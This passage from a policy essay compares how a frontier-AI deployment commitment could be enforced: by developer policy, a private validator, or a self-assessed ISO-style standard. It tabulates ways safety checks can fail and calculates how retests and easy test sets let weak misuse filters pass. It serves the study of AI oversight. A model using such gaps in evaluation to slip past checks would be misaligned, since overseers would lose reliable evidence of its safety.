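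Finally, states treat frontier AI as a strategic technology. ITPro reports that the White House temporarily banned exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models over security concerns. Such a government may not let its experts discuss those models' capabilities with a committee that includes its rivals. It may also suspect the motives behind other countries' drafts. In 2018 an ISO/IEC committee rejected two encryption methods designed by the US National Security Agency, after experts from several countries, including American allies, questioned the agency's motives.

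That committee wrote many encryption standards before the dispute and more after it, so mistrust doesn't make agreement impossible. The United States and China both took part in the April 2026 meeting on AI testing. They are more likely to agree on how to run a test than on which results should keep a product off the market.

### One commitment, three routes

Suppose the hypothetical developer commits to "no deployment above capability threshold X without safeguard Y". A model crosses X if it could substantially help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and Y is a set of filters that block 99% of dangerous requests. The commitment could take three forms. In the first, it's part of the developer's own policy. In the second, a private validator like SBTi sets X and Y, examines the evidence before each release and publishes its decision. In the third, an ISO-style standard requires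 the developer to set thresholds and test against them by a prescribed method, but allows self-assessment, so the developer's own safety team checks compliance.

| What goes wrong | Developer's policy | Private validator | ISO-style standard, self-assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test for X is too easy, so a dangerous model passes | Probably missed | Caught if the validator runs its own tests, but not if it only reads the developer's | Caught if the prescribed method is demanding and the team follows it |
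| The filters block 95% and the developer releases the model anyway | A breach, which the developer may keep to itself | Caught before release, and approval refused | A nonconformity, if the team records it |
| The developer first lowers Y to 95% | Allowed | Caught, because Y belongs to the validator | Allowed, with an explanation |
| Staff use the model internally before the filters work | Allowed if "deployment" means public release | Depends on the validator's definition | Depends on the standard's definition |
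| An update after release weakens the filters | Missed unless the developer retests | Missed until the next review | Caught if the standard requires a new test after each update |

The validator catches the most failures, but only if it can examine the model. SBTi's reviewers worked from inventories that companies supplied, and a validator that relied on information from the developer would miss the first failure. It also could not stop the release in the second case. It could refuse its approval, but that would matter only if customers, insurers or governments cared.

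The ISO-style standard is weakest in the third row. It could set Y at 99% for everyone, but countries would then need to agree on the figure and revise it as attacks on filters improved. Whether either outside route covers internal use depends on its definition, and a good definition would include it. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use because a model can do harm without reaching a customer.

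A formal standard is most useful for specifying the test. Suppose the filters block 95% of dangerous requests, and the safety team tests them with 20. If each request has the same independent chance of getting through, the probability of blocking all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If the team may run the test three times, with new requests each time, and report the best result, the probability of reporting a perfect score rises to 74%.

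A standard could require 300 requests, allow at most three failures and prohibit retests without a change to the filters. The same filters would then pass only about once in 6,000 attempts. Filters that really blocked 99% would fail about a third of the time, so the developer would need to block more than 99% or ask for a larger sample. These rules don't require countries to agree on how dangerous a model may be. But someone has to choose the 300 requests, and a safety team assessing its own company could choose easy ones.
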